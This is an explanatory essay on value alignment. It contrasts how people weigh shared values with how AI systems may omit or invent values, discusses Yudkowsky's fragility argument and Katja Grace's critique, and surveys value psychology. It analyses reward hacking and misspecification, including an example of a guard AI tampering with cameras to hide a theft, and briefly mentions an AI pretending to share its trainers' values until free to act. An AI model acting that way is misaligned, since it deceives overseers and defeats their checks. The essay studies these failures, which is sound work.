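# Weighing shared values differently and missing a value altogether: human disagreement compared with AI error

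## What it means to weigh a concern differently, to lack it, or to invent it

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. Much of its literature contrasts two kinds of disagreement. On a common view, people who disagree about morality care about the same things in different proportions. One voter puts liberty ahead of equality and her neighbour does the opposite, but each can appreciate the other's reasons. An AI system might instead give no importance to something people care about, or pursue something no person values.

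In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with today's methods would wipe out humanity. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, argues that loading some human values into a machine differs from loading all of them at a low weight. According to the page, people share an "enormous reef of values" and seldom notice it because they mostly deal with one another.

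### Concerns and weights

An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person or a machine. A concern, also called a dimension of value, is one thing an agent cares about for its own sake, pictured as an axis along which outcomes can be better or worse. The weight of a concern is how much it counts against the others in the agent's choices. With $n$ concerns, an agent's values then look like this:

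$$V = w_1\,u(x_1) + w_2\,u(x_2) + \dots + w_n\,u(x_n)$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th good in an outcome, $w_i$ is that good's weight, and $u$ converts an amount of a good into value. The agent picks the available outcome with the highest $V$.

Lists of this kind predate the worry about AI. Decision analysts use them to compare options that are good in several respects. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes the approach as divide and conquer, which means scoring each option on each attribute and then combining the scores, typically by adding them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory names ten basic values, similarly describes each person as ranking values by priority and being guided by trade-offs among competing values.

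Suppose a small town has 100 units of resources to divide among clinics, gardens and meeting places, which serve health, beauty and friendship respectively. Ana weights the three values 50/30/20, and Ben weights them 40/40/20. Two machines could run the budget. The friendless machine weights health and beauty in Ana's ratio of five to three but has no term for friendship. The button machine has all three of Ana's concerns in her proportions, plus a term for the number of grey buttons, which nobody wears or looks at, in a warehouse outside town.

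Health has Ana's largest weight, but she does not spend all 100 units on it because it has diminishing returns, as the other goods do. Each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, so the first clinic saves many more lives than the tenth. Without diminishing returns, $u$ would be a straight line, a unit of health would always add more value than a unit of anything else, and Ana would build only clinics. If $u$ is a logarithm, which is a common choice, her spending matches her weights exactly, and she divides the budget 50, 30 and 20.

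So the weight of a concern is different from the value of one more unit of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) call the second sensitivity, which they define as the value a little more of a good would add, relative to how much of the available resources it would use. Ana's weight on health stays at 50, while her sensitivity to health falls with each added clinic.

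The weighted sum is a simplification that helps distinguish errors but is open to serious objection. Adding scores makes sense only if how a person ranks options on some attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others, a condition Morton calls preferential independence. Ana violates it if a garden matters a great deal to her in a town where people have friends to walk with, but very little in a town where they don't. If Anyone Builds It makes a related point about conservation. Many people's wish to preserve the natural world is mixed up with a dislike of suffering, rather than acting separately like a term in a sum, so given the means they would probably edit out the parasites that eat living animals from the inside.

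### Kinds of difference

Ana and Ben differ by reweighting, meaning that they share all their concerns but give them different positive weights. In AI research, the corresponding error is usually called misweighting, and it usually occurs in a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes that a system is trained to satisfy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote deliberately wrong reward functions for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and epidemic policy, and sorted the errors by type. In their example of misweighting, a traffic controller should reduce both commute time and acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions), and its reward function includes both but penalizes acceleration too little.

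The friendless machine has an omitted concern, meaning one that people have but the machine's values lack. One of Pan and colleagues' epidemic controllers has one too, because its reward covers public health and the economy but leaves out political cost. Designers often omit a concern because it is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

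Lacking a value differs in kind from taking the other side in an argument about it. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the first case to meeting an alien without a sense of humour. Two comedians can disagree about which joke is funnier, but the alien has no stake in the matter, and its existence doesn't show that jokes aren't funny.

Grey buttons are an invented concern, something an agent values for its own sake that people do not value. It may be a by-product of training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a compact picture of how a learned reward can come to contain one:

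$$r = \alpha\, q + (1-\alpha)\, s, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The term $q$ is what people actually find acceptable. The term $s$ is a spurious feature that earned good ratings in the training data but is unrelated to acceptability once the system is in use. Answer length might be an example, if raters tended to prefer long answers. At $\alpha = 1$ the invented concern drops out, and at values between 0 and 1 the system pursues both $q$ and $s$.

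Scope is the set of beings or situations to which an agent applies a concern. An agent can get the scope wrong even when its list of concerns and their weights are right. The scope can be too narrow. Pan and colleagues suggest that a city that finds it too costly to monitor traffic speed everywhere might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets. Scope can also be too wide. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an imagined future in which an AI counts nearly all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

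The remaining case on the list is zero weight, in which the agent understands the concern, and may apply it elsewhere, but gives it no weight in a given choice or for a given group. Suppose Ben treasures his own friends but would spend no units on visiting rooms at the town prison. He gives prisoners' friendships zero weight. One could also say that the scope of his concern for friendship excludes prisoners, and for groups of people the two descriptions are equivalent.

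### Zero weight and absence

In a weighted sum, a concern with zero weight has the same effect as a missing one. Ben and the friendless machine would both leave visiting rooms out of the prison, and nobody could tell from that decision which of them lacks the concern and which gives it zero weight.

This matters for methods that infer values from choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a common practice of fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outcomes and deriving a reward function from the result. If all the choices come from situations where a concern has zero weight, the data are the same as if the concern did not exist. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that alignment work tends to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, a view that philosophers increasingly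 doubt.

The two cases differ in how they could change. Ben already minds loneliness, so he could be moved by someone asking him why it is bad for his neighbour but doesn't matter for a prisoner. An afternoon in the prison might move him more. The same argument would only give the friendless machine information. It may learn that people with friends live longer, and build meeting halls to serve the health term in its objective. It would close them if it found a more efficient way to lengthen lives, so building them wouldn't mean it had come to value friendship, though it might look that way.

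Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that once the values are gone, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back." *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds two comparisons. Ethics lectures have no effect on a person who is moved by neither morality nor empathy. And people who learn that evolution shaped them to reproduce understand the process but remain unmoved by its "goal", so they do not devote their lives to donating to sperm and egg banks. These analogies do not establish how often argument succeeds with a person whose concern is only switched off rather than missing.

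Understanding a concern is therefore not enough to show that an agent has it. Language models learn from human writing, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that this training plausibly gives a system human-like representations of ideas such as honesty very early on, though the system could still know what honesty means without being motivated by it. It makes sense to say that an agent has a concern only if the concern can motivate it. If friendship doesn't sway an agent in this case but does in some other choice, or on behalf of some other group, the agent has the concern and gives it zero weight here. If friendship never sways the agent, the concern is missing, however well the agent can define the word. Telling these cases apart requires looking at a wide range of decisions, since a single decision is compatible with both. The test also concerns only what argument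 and experience can change from the inside. Engineers might still install a missing concern from the outside by retraining the system.

### A concern fixed on the wrong thing

A third machine has a health term that responds to how healthy people look, so it spends the clinic money on rouge and good lighting. It omits the concern for being healthy, because nothing in its values favours a working heart over a failing one, even though its list seems to include health with the right weight. It also invents a concern, because it values colour in a dying man's cheeks, which people want mostly as a sign of health and would not pay for for its own sake. The misplaced concern is therefore both an omission and an invention. In the formula above, this is the case $\alpha = 0$, where the real term has dropped out and only the spurious one is left.

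In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except the idea that feelings should correspond to something outside the mind. It repeatedly feels as if it is making a discovery or helping a friend, without ever doing either.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a real example, software that allocates police patrols. On a charitable reading, the software is meant to reduce crime, but its formal objective is typically to predict where crime will occur. Districts with a history of heavy policing produce more arrests, and those arrests become data for the next model, which assigns still more police to the same districts.

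Pan and colleagues put such substitutions in a class they call ontological misspecification, in which the true and the mistaken reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Their standard example replaces commute time with average vehicle speed as a measure of congestion. But the class also includes the epidemic controller whose reward leaves out political cost, which is an omission, and a video-game agent whose reward adds a penalty for shooting, which is closer to an invention. A researcher would have to separate these cases to find out whether omissions do more harm than inventions.

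### Proxies and strong optimization

A proxy is the objective a system is given or learns, as opposed to the one its designers intended. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of today's language models build proxies from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check answers automatically. The paper calls a proxy misspecified whenever it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Weighing a value differently can change that order, as can omitting it. If Ben's values were used as a proxy for Ana's, they would rank some budgets in an order she rejects. The definition therefore covers every kind of error without distinguishing one from another.

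Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved when his food did too. Gold was his proxy for what he wanted, and he forgot to mention that he also needed to eat. He starved only because the wish came true in full. If he had merely been good at finding gold, he would have grown rich and could still have eaten, despite the same omission.

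Strong optimization means pursuing an objective by searching over so many options, with so much power to act, that the outcome lies far from anything familiar. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a humanoid robot. If a random, untrained network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot given a random scoring rule for its camera images would do all it could to bring about high-scoring images, and a world that produces them may look nothing like the present one. In their account, the danger comes from the robot's competence. Pan and colleagues use a more modest notion in their experiments, optimization power, which they define as the effective range of strategies open to an agent. A larger model, longer training, finer control over actions or better observations can all widen that range.

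A wider search matters because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, two slightly different sets of values can favor the same choices within a restricted range of options but different choices when something searches much harder over a much larger range. In the town, the friendless machine might at first improve health by funding football clubs, which would also lead to friendships. Given more options, it might find that a private room with a treadmill and a drip produces more health for the same money. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, and says it still needs an account of when and why the two sets of values stop favoring the same choices. The claim that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in an agent's values leads to the loss of most value under strong optimization, depends on that account.

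A low weight might behave very differently from a missing one because of diminishing returns. Suppose a machine gives friendship a weight of 1 and health a weight of 99. Each new clinic adds less than the last, so eventually a meeting hall becomes the better purchase even for this machine. *If Anyone Builds It* refers to this effect when it describes a low weighting that comes to the fore once other values are saturated. A machine that gives friendship no weight never reaches that point.

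### Two questions

Do people differ from one another by weighing the same values differently, while machines differ from people by missing some values and inventing others? And does the type of error determine how bad the result is, or do other factors matter more, such as the size of the error, the strength of the optimization, and whether anyone can still correct the error?

People might lack some of each other's concerns altogether, and Carlsmith asks how different human hearts really are. He also notes that if differences between people prove harmless even when someone optimizes hard, that is some evidence about how much harm to expect from some differences between people and machines. If Ben lacked one of Ana's concerns entirely, and Ana still lived happily in the town he designed, then omission alone could not explain why the machine's town must be so much worse.

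## The argument that losing one component ruins the rest, and its critics

The best-known argument that omitting a single value can ruin the rest is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky was answering people who expect a civilization of minds quite unlike ours to find value in its own goals, and who think it narrow-minded to object. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects no human could follow, and he thinks a good future looks roughly like that. But he expects a future with almost nothing of worth in it unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in detail, together with the standards by which people revise those morals.

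The argument has four steps. First, valuable things exist because some agent that values them acts to produce them. Second, human value has many dimensions, and losing just one of them can leave a future with almost no value. Third, a mind that lacks such a dimension won't acquire it by becoming more intelligent. Fourth, the standard for telling improvement from mere change exists only in human brains, so if human values stop shaping the future, nobody will be left who wants to repair the loss.

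Yudkowsky supports the second step with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all of human value. The first lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second is the mind that feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. Yudkowsky adds that this mind would create a good future if it also pursued the things those feelings are about, so the two futures differ by a single requirement. The third mind makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, but he takes the possibility seriously. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns that a superintelligence won't necessarily be conscious "in the ways that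 count."

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important values to keep. He argues that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future, and that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved all three.

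A plain sum of goods doesn't behave like this. In a sum, a town with clinics and gardens but no friendship keeps whatever value the clinics and gardens contribute. For one missing good to wipe out the others, the goods have to combine more like the factors of a product:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times x_3$$

If values multiply, a zero in any one of them makes the total zero. (Ana's town already works this way if $u$ is a logarithm, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and it falls without limit as any one good approaches zero.) Yudkowsky's three examples look like factors. Novelty affects how much the thousandth identical evening of music with friends is worth, rather than being a separate good alongside music and friendship. Consciousness, if he is right about it, multiplies everything. A liking for gardens is probably a term in a sum, which would fit his remark that some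 losses are survivable.

### Whether any capable agent would get bored

Some critics of the boredom example reply that engineers needn't worry about leaving boredom out, because any competent machine would develop it anyway. They argue that an agent that keeps doing the same thing misses better ways of reaching its goals, so any agent that has to do science or build spaceships will learn to vary what it does. A gold-mining machine might never tire of digging, but it would drop a line of research that had stopped producing useful results.

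Yudkowsky answers that exploration is useful only up to a point. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness, and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up a galaxy and a million years trying every plausible cheesecake without repeating one. Once further tasting would bring almost no improvement, it turns the other galaxies into the best recipe it has found and eats that forever.

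A simple inequality shows why. Suppose trying a new recipe costs $c$, the tastiness the agent expects to give up on that serving. The new recipe has probability $p$ of beating the current best, by an amount $g$ per serving, and $n$ servings remain. An agent that cares only about taste keeps experimenting as long as

$$p\,g\,n > c$$

With a billion galaxies ahead, $n$ is so large that even a slim chance of a slight improvement is worth taking. But $p$ and $g$ shrink as the agent runs out of promising ideas, and $n$ shrinks with every serving, so eventually the inequality fails and the agent stops exploring for good. A person who enjoys variety for its own sake gets an extra benefit $v$ from any new recipe, so she experiments as long as $p\,g\,n + v > c$, and she never stops if $v > c$.

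*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* treats curiosity the same way. A curious person pokes at an odd patch of ground and occasionally finds buried treasure. A machine could learn that such checks sometimes pay off, and investigate odd patches whenever doing so takes little effort, without enjoying discovery. It would have no reason to make itself enjoy discovery either, just as few people would want a drug that made opening car doors thrilling, even though opening them is useful.

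This refutes the claim that competence brings a love of novelty, but it doesn't settle whether a particular trained machine would have one. Evolution selected for exploration because it was useful, and produced creatures that enjoy novelty for its own sake. The supplement grants that language models might likewise end up with useful habits mixed into their ultimate goals, but adds that an AI might later replace a curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation. By the same reasoning as in the car-door drug example, an AI would do that only if it didn't value curiosity for its own sake, so the prediction depends on the AI having the drive without endorsing it.

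Even a machine that gets bored could have the wrong form of boredom. People don't count a video-game level as new just because its pixels have changed shade slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that they want novelty in the middle range, from activities that teach them something new, and that they rightly don't need it in basic routines such as breathing or very general activities such as thinking. Aliens who found a new shade of pixel refreshing would seem to us to be doing one thing forever. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, similarly argues that an AI capable of boredom wouldn't be bored by the things that bore people.

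Some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that the essay describes people in general. One said that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and another said that some players enjoy thousands of rounds of the same racing game. If these readers are right, people give novelty very different weights, and Yudkowsky gives it a relatively high one. That weakens his account of boredom more than it weakens the thought experiment, because someone who loves a racing game may still be appalled by the idea of repeating one identical race forever.

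### A region of acceptable values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects to the word "fragile." People call a vase fragile when a light knock breaks it, but Yudkowsky's examples delete a component altogether. Grace says the resulting loss of value implies little about the effect of smaller errors, which she thinks are the relevant kind for a system that learns to imitate people from a large amount of data.

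In her own picture, human values probably differ somewhat even after everyone has reflected for as long as they like, so they fill a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. The same person might even end up in different parts of the region depending on accidents in how they reflected. A machine's values may differ from the ones its trainers aimed at and still fall inside the region. Ana would then have no more reason to fear the machine than to fear a future run by Ben.

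Grace adds a larger region of agents whose values aren't acceptable in themselves but who behave acceptably because of incentives, as most evil people do. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents. She also concedes that Ana might lose a great deal under Ben if his ideal future is far worse than hers by her standard. But if human values diverge that much when pursued to extremes, the problem isn't specific to AI.

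Grace expects $d$ to be small because people also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so a machine's errors might be about as large as the variation among people, and more data would shrink them. She makes an exception for a machine that learns some other goal and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act, since that goal could be almost anything. Apart from this case, she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. For example, a machine that valued satisfaction slightly more relative to joy doesn't seem like a disaster to her, even across a whole galaxy.

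Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose immediately looks wrong, so by Yudkowsky's standard faces are fragile too. Yet programs that learn from photographs almost never produce a noseless face. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept repeating the conclusion after machine learning had changed the method.

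Her point about the method is good, but the region argument can't rest on distance alone. Suppose Cleo gives friendship a weight of 1 out of 100 and a machine gives it 0. They are much closer to each other than Ana is to Ben. But given enough resources, Cleo will build a meeting hall once the returns on her other projects diminish, and the machine never will. So a small change that takes one weight to zero can leave the human region, even though the larger difference between Ana and Ben stays within it.

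### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

In October 2022 defenders of the fragility argument replied to Grace by granting part of her case. Some small errors really are harmless, and the proof is short. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$ and $\hat U(s)$ the machine's score for it, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $a$ be the outcome that is truly best and $b$ the one the machine picks. Then

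$$U(b) \ge \hat U(b) - \varepsilon \ge \hat U(a) - \varepsilon$$

$$\hat U(a) - \varepsilon \ge U(a) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle inequality holds because the machine scored $b$ at least as high as $a$, and the other two hold because its scores are never off by more than $\varepsilon$. So the regret, the value lost by letting the machine choose, is at most $2\varepsilon$. If outcomes range from 0 to 100 and the machine is never wrong by more than one point, people lose at most two points. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so the guarantee holds however strongly the machine optimizes.

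But it depends on the word "never." Training can show that a machine's errors are small on the cases people tested, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, the best of them worth 100. The machine scores every outcome correctly except a worthless one, which it scores at 101. Its average error is about a ten-thousandth of a point. An agent choosing at random would pick the worthless outcome about once in a million tries, but an agent that searches all the options for the highest score would pick it every time.

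Grace's critics fear errors of this second sort. Suppose people train a machine to guard a building and reward it whenever the cameras show that all is well. The reward is accurate on ordinary days, but it is just as high when a burglar has emptied the building and the machine has tampered with the cameras to hide the theft. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a machine that predicted the raters' approval perfectly would still score the tampering highly. On this view, most differences between people are of the harmless sort, since Ana and Ben would both object to the tampering if they knew about it.

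The camera example also partly supplies the catastrophic slight difference that Grace couldn't find. Yudkowsky's second omission is a better candidate than boredom, because people get bored every day and write about it at length, so a system trained on their writing would have plenty of evidence about boredom. But in ordinary life it is hard to get the full feeling of having a friend without having one, so a rule that scores only the feeling would agree with a rule that scores the friendship in almost every familiar case. Someone checking the machine's choices would call the error tiny even though a whole concern was missing, so Grace's contrast between small errors and deleted components doesn't hold here.

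### Typical faces and the most face-like image

The same distinction matters for the face analogy. A face generator is trained to turn random numbers into images that resemble a set of photographs. Nearly all the people in the photographs have noses, so nearly all the generated faces do too. Generating faces is a good test of whether a machine can produce typical examples of something.

If a program rates images by how face-like they are, the highest-rated image among all possible arrangements of pixels probably won't be a face. The program learned from a limited set of images, and its ratings are more or less accidental for the enormous number of arrangements unlike any of them. Some of those ratings will be very high, and a thorough search will find them, as in the case of the million outcomes.

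Grace's defenders answer that nobody makes faces this way. If a user sets the generator's random numbers to their most likely values, the result is an ordinary face, so asking a model for something very typical needn't produce a monster. Her critics reply that typical examples won't be enough, because developers want AI systems to do things no person has ever done, and there are no examples of those to imitate. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a scoring rule rates highly.

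Current language models learn first by imitating human text. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that developers then train "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed at a task. The face analogy fits the first stage well but the second rather badly. Finding out how much the second stage distorts what a model learned in the first requires studying actual models.

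### The 2025 book and its critics

The fragility argument returned in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in a reply to their own critics, describe as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the story of a superintelligence that lacks only a preference for novelty, but they do not offer it as a forecast. They argue that engineers skilled enough to make a machine care about everything else would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished. They now use the story to make a weaker point, that a machine can share many human desires and still cause a catastrophe. They take messier failures more seriously, such as an AI with a strange version of curiosity and a wish to preserve human beings after editing them to its taste.

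The supplement also moves away from the idea that engineers would have to list every value. In principle, they could build a machine that aims at whatever people are trying to do, and leaving a value out would then matter much less. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unrealistic with present training methods. They also warn against inferring values from good behaviour, since a machine that acts nicely 95 percent of the time needn't be 95 percent nice. That warning fits the defenders' reply to Grace, which holds that nearly all the damage occurs in the few cases nobody has checked.

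In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a September 2025 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would apply to our descendants too, because culture and natural selection will change them in ways nobody can predict. If unpredictable change destroys value, it should destroy value in them as well. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence AI only at the start. Some people he spoke to said that AI might change faster than human descendants would, but he considers cultural change fairly fast too.

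A comment under the post replies that most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, yet engineers routinely change engine designs without ruining them because they know what an engine is for. Random changes to the blueprint would ruin the engine. This analogy answers Hanson's objection when people who hold the values guide the change. It is less clear that it separates descendants from machines, because much cultural change is unplanned drift, while AI developers choose training data and rewards with a purpose, even if they can't predict everything that results.

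*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, claiming that the older arguments rest on an outdated premise. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom could fairly say that no one knew how to express a goal such as happiness in code. Language models learn what the word means from human writing, and further training can then push them towards behaviour that their developers describe in English. The essay concludes that such models have human-like values by default, so developers were never drawing from the whole space of possible values. It calls the problem tractable but not solved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving and models sometimes fail without being tricked. It also expects training on objectives unrelated to people to produce less human-like values, a concession close to the worry of Grace's critics about what happens once search replaces imitation.

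### What would settle the exchange

Experiments can't settle whether an eternity of one perfect moment would be nearly worthless, because that is a judgement about value. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason to avoid collapsing into pure pleasure once people had met their other obligations. The claim that a taste-maximizing machine eventually stops exploring is mathematical and holds for any machine with that goal.

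Grace's argument rests on the empirical premise that learned values stay close to human ones in situations unlike the training data, but her evidence from faces comes from situations that resemble that data. Her critics assume that training leaves large errors in unfamiliar situations, and that developers will build systems that search hard enough to find them. Their camera example shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are.

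Researchers could test the two views by training a scoring rule on people's judgements and then searching for the options it scores highest, widening the search step by step. At each step, a new group of people would rate the options found. If Grace is right, their ratings should keep rising with the rule's scores, whereas her critics would expect the ratings to rise for a while and then fall as the scores continue to increase. The failures would also help distinguish a missing concern, which should leave the same thing lacking each time, from a slightly wrong weight, which should only shift the balance between concerns. The raters would need to know everything relevant about each option, because if they saw only the picture from the tampered cameras, they would give the emptied building the highest rating.

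## Human values mapped from words and questionnaires

Grace's picture of a region of acceptable values depends on people's values lying fairly close together. Psychologists test this in two main ways. Some collect a language's words for things people value and look for patterns in how speakers rate them. Others start from a theory of what people must care about and write a questionnaire to fit it. Both groups report dimensions of value that describe how people differ, so they can leave out concerns that everyone shares.

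### Finding dimensions in a dictionary

The lexical method assumes that people coin words for whatever matters in their daily lives, which would make a dictionary a rough inventory of human concerns. In 2002 the Estonian psychologists Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik became the first to apply the method to values. They found 560 value words in Estonian, cut the list to 78, and had people rate themselves on each word. They then found six groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together, and labelled them benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization.

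The last step is factor analysis. In a small invented example, four people rate five words from 0 (not important) to 7 (supremely important).

| | Obedience | Tradition | Wealth | Fame | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Finn | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Gita | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The researcher first works out how far each rating lies from the average for its word. The average for obedience is 4, so Dan and Eva are 2 above it and the other two are 2 below. For tradition the four differences are 3, 1, −3 and −1. The correlation between two words combines these differences:

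$$r = \frac{\sum d_x d_y}{\sqrt{\sum d_x^2 \; \sum d_y^2}}$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are one person's differences from the average on the two words, and the sums run over all four people. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For obedience and tradition, the numerator is 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 16 and the denominator is the square root of 16 × 20, so $r$ is about 0.89. Wealth and fame also correlate at 0.89. Obedience is unrelated to both wealth and fame. Tradition is unrelated to wealth and weakly related to fame (0.2).

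Next, the researcher looks for a few underlying scores that could reproduce most of these correlations. Many lexical researchers use principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. In this method each word contributes one unit of variance, so the first four words contribute four units. The best score accounts for 2.0 of those units. It measures how highly someone rates all four words, so Dan scores highest and Gita lowest. The second-best score accounts for another 1.8 and contrasts obedience and tradition with wealth and fame, with Eva at one end and Finn at the other. Together the two scores account for 95 percent of the variance.

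The researcher can then rotate the axes by replacing the two scores with mixtures of them. A turn of 45 degrees gives one factor for obedience and tradition and another for wealth and fame. The rotated pair still accounts for 95 percent of the variation, and most people would find its factors easier to name. The researcher can't tell from the mathematics which pair, if either, is the true dimensions of these people's values.

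### A concern with no variance

Friendship has the highest ratings in the table, but the researcher has to drop it before running the factor analysis. All four people gave it a 7, so every difference from the average is zero, and the correlation between friendship and any other word is zero divided by zero. If the list had included grey buttons in a warehouse, everyone would have rated them 0, and the researcher would have had to drop them too. Factor analysis therefore can't distinguish something everyone values equally highly from something nobody cares about.

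Real ratings are never quite so uniform. If Gita gave friendship a 6, the word would have some variance, and the analysis would scale that small disagreement up to the same size as the large one about wealth. But any factor that then included friendship would reflect who answered 6 instead of 7, and Gita might have marked 6 by mistake.

Researchers often subtract each person's average from her ratings, because some people rate everything highly. In the table, this gives friendship a score of 0.4 for Dan and 3.6 for Gita. Friendship now appears to vary a lot, but only because the ratings of the other four words do.

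Suppose the friendless machine joined the sample and gave a 0 to both friendship and a sixth word, companionship, which all four people had rated 7. The two words would then correlate perfectly and form their own factor. So a dimension on which all people score the same shows up only when the sample includes someone who scores differently. A list of factors found among people is therefore a poor checklist for a machine's values, because the concerns that every person has are the ones most likely to be missing from it.

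The evidence for universal concerns has to come from earlier in the process, where the lexical researcher's word list still includes friendship, with an average rating of 7. But the list may be incomplete. Yudkowsky's second imagined mind has the feeling of helping friends but no actual friends, and few survey designers would think to ask people whether they want their friends to exist.

### Schwartz's circle

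Shalom Schwartz derived ten types of value from theory. He reasoned that people everywhere have bodily needs, must coordinate with one another, and must keep their groups alive, and that values express these requirements as conscious goals. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) evaluated the ten types with 97 samples from 44 countries. An earlier version of the theory had an eleventh type, spirituality, which he left out because it didn't have a consistent meaning across cultures.

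The table lists the ten values in their usual order around a circle. The ranks come from Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), which averaged ratings from 13 nations.

| Value | What it covers | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 2–3 |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | 8 |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | 7 |
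| Achievement | success by social standards | 6 |
| Power | control over people and resources | 10 |
| Security | safety and stability | 4 |
| Conformity | restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs | 9 |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one sees often | 1 |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | 2–3 |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, so one action can often serve both. A parachute jump, for example, is exciting and may also be pleasant. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so a person who wants excitement usually has to give up some security. Researchers test this arrangement with multidimensional scaling, which places values with similar patterns of ratings close together on a map. The distances on this map are between values and don't measure how far one person's values are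 from another's.

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. For example, they split universalism into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature. They also added humility and face (protecting one's public image). Schwartz and Cieciuch tested this version on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021). Respondents read 57 short descriptions of what matters to another person and rated how much that person resembled them. When the researchers pooled the groups with equal weight, the nineteen values fell in exactly the predicted order. When they analyzed the groups separately, all 49 matched the pooled map on its first axis and 40 matched it closely on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second axis.

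Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version of the questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently. This is good evidence that Chinese respondents can tell these values apart. It can't show whether the list is complete, because respondents rate only the values on it.

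Schwartz and his collaborators did look for omissions. Researchers in 18 countries each added up to six values they considered important locally and missing from the survey. Schwartz and Bardi report that every addition correlated with existing values in the part of the circle where its content would place it. They concluded that the ten types probably leave out nothing significant. This check has the weakness described above. It can show that people who care about a local value also tend to care about, say, tradition, but the two could still be separate concerns, just as height and weight are different things even though tall people tend to be heavy. And if everyone in a country held the added value equally strongly, it wouldn't correlate with anything.

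### Why the number of dimensions keeps changing

Researchers derived six values from Estonian words, while Schwartz's lists contain ten or nineteen. These counts don't necessarily conflict, because they depend partly on which words researchers include and how finely they divide the results.

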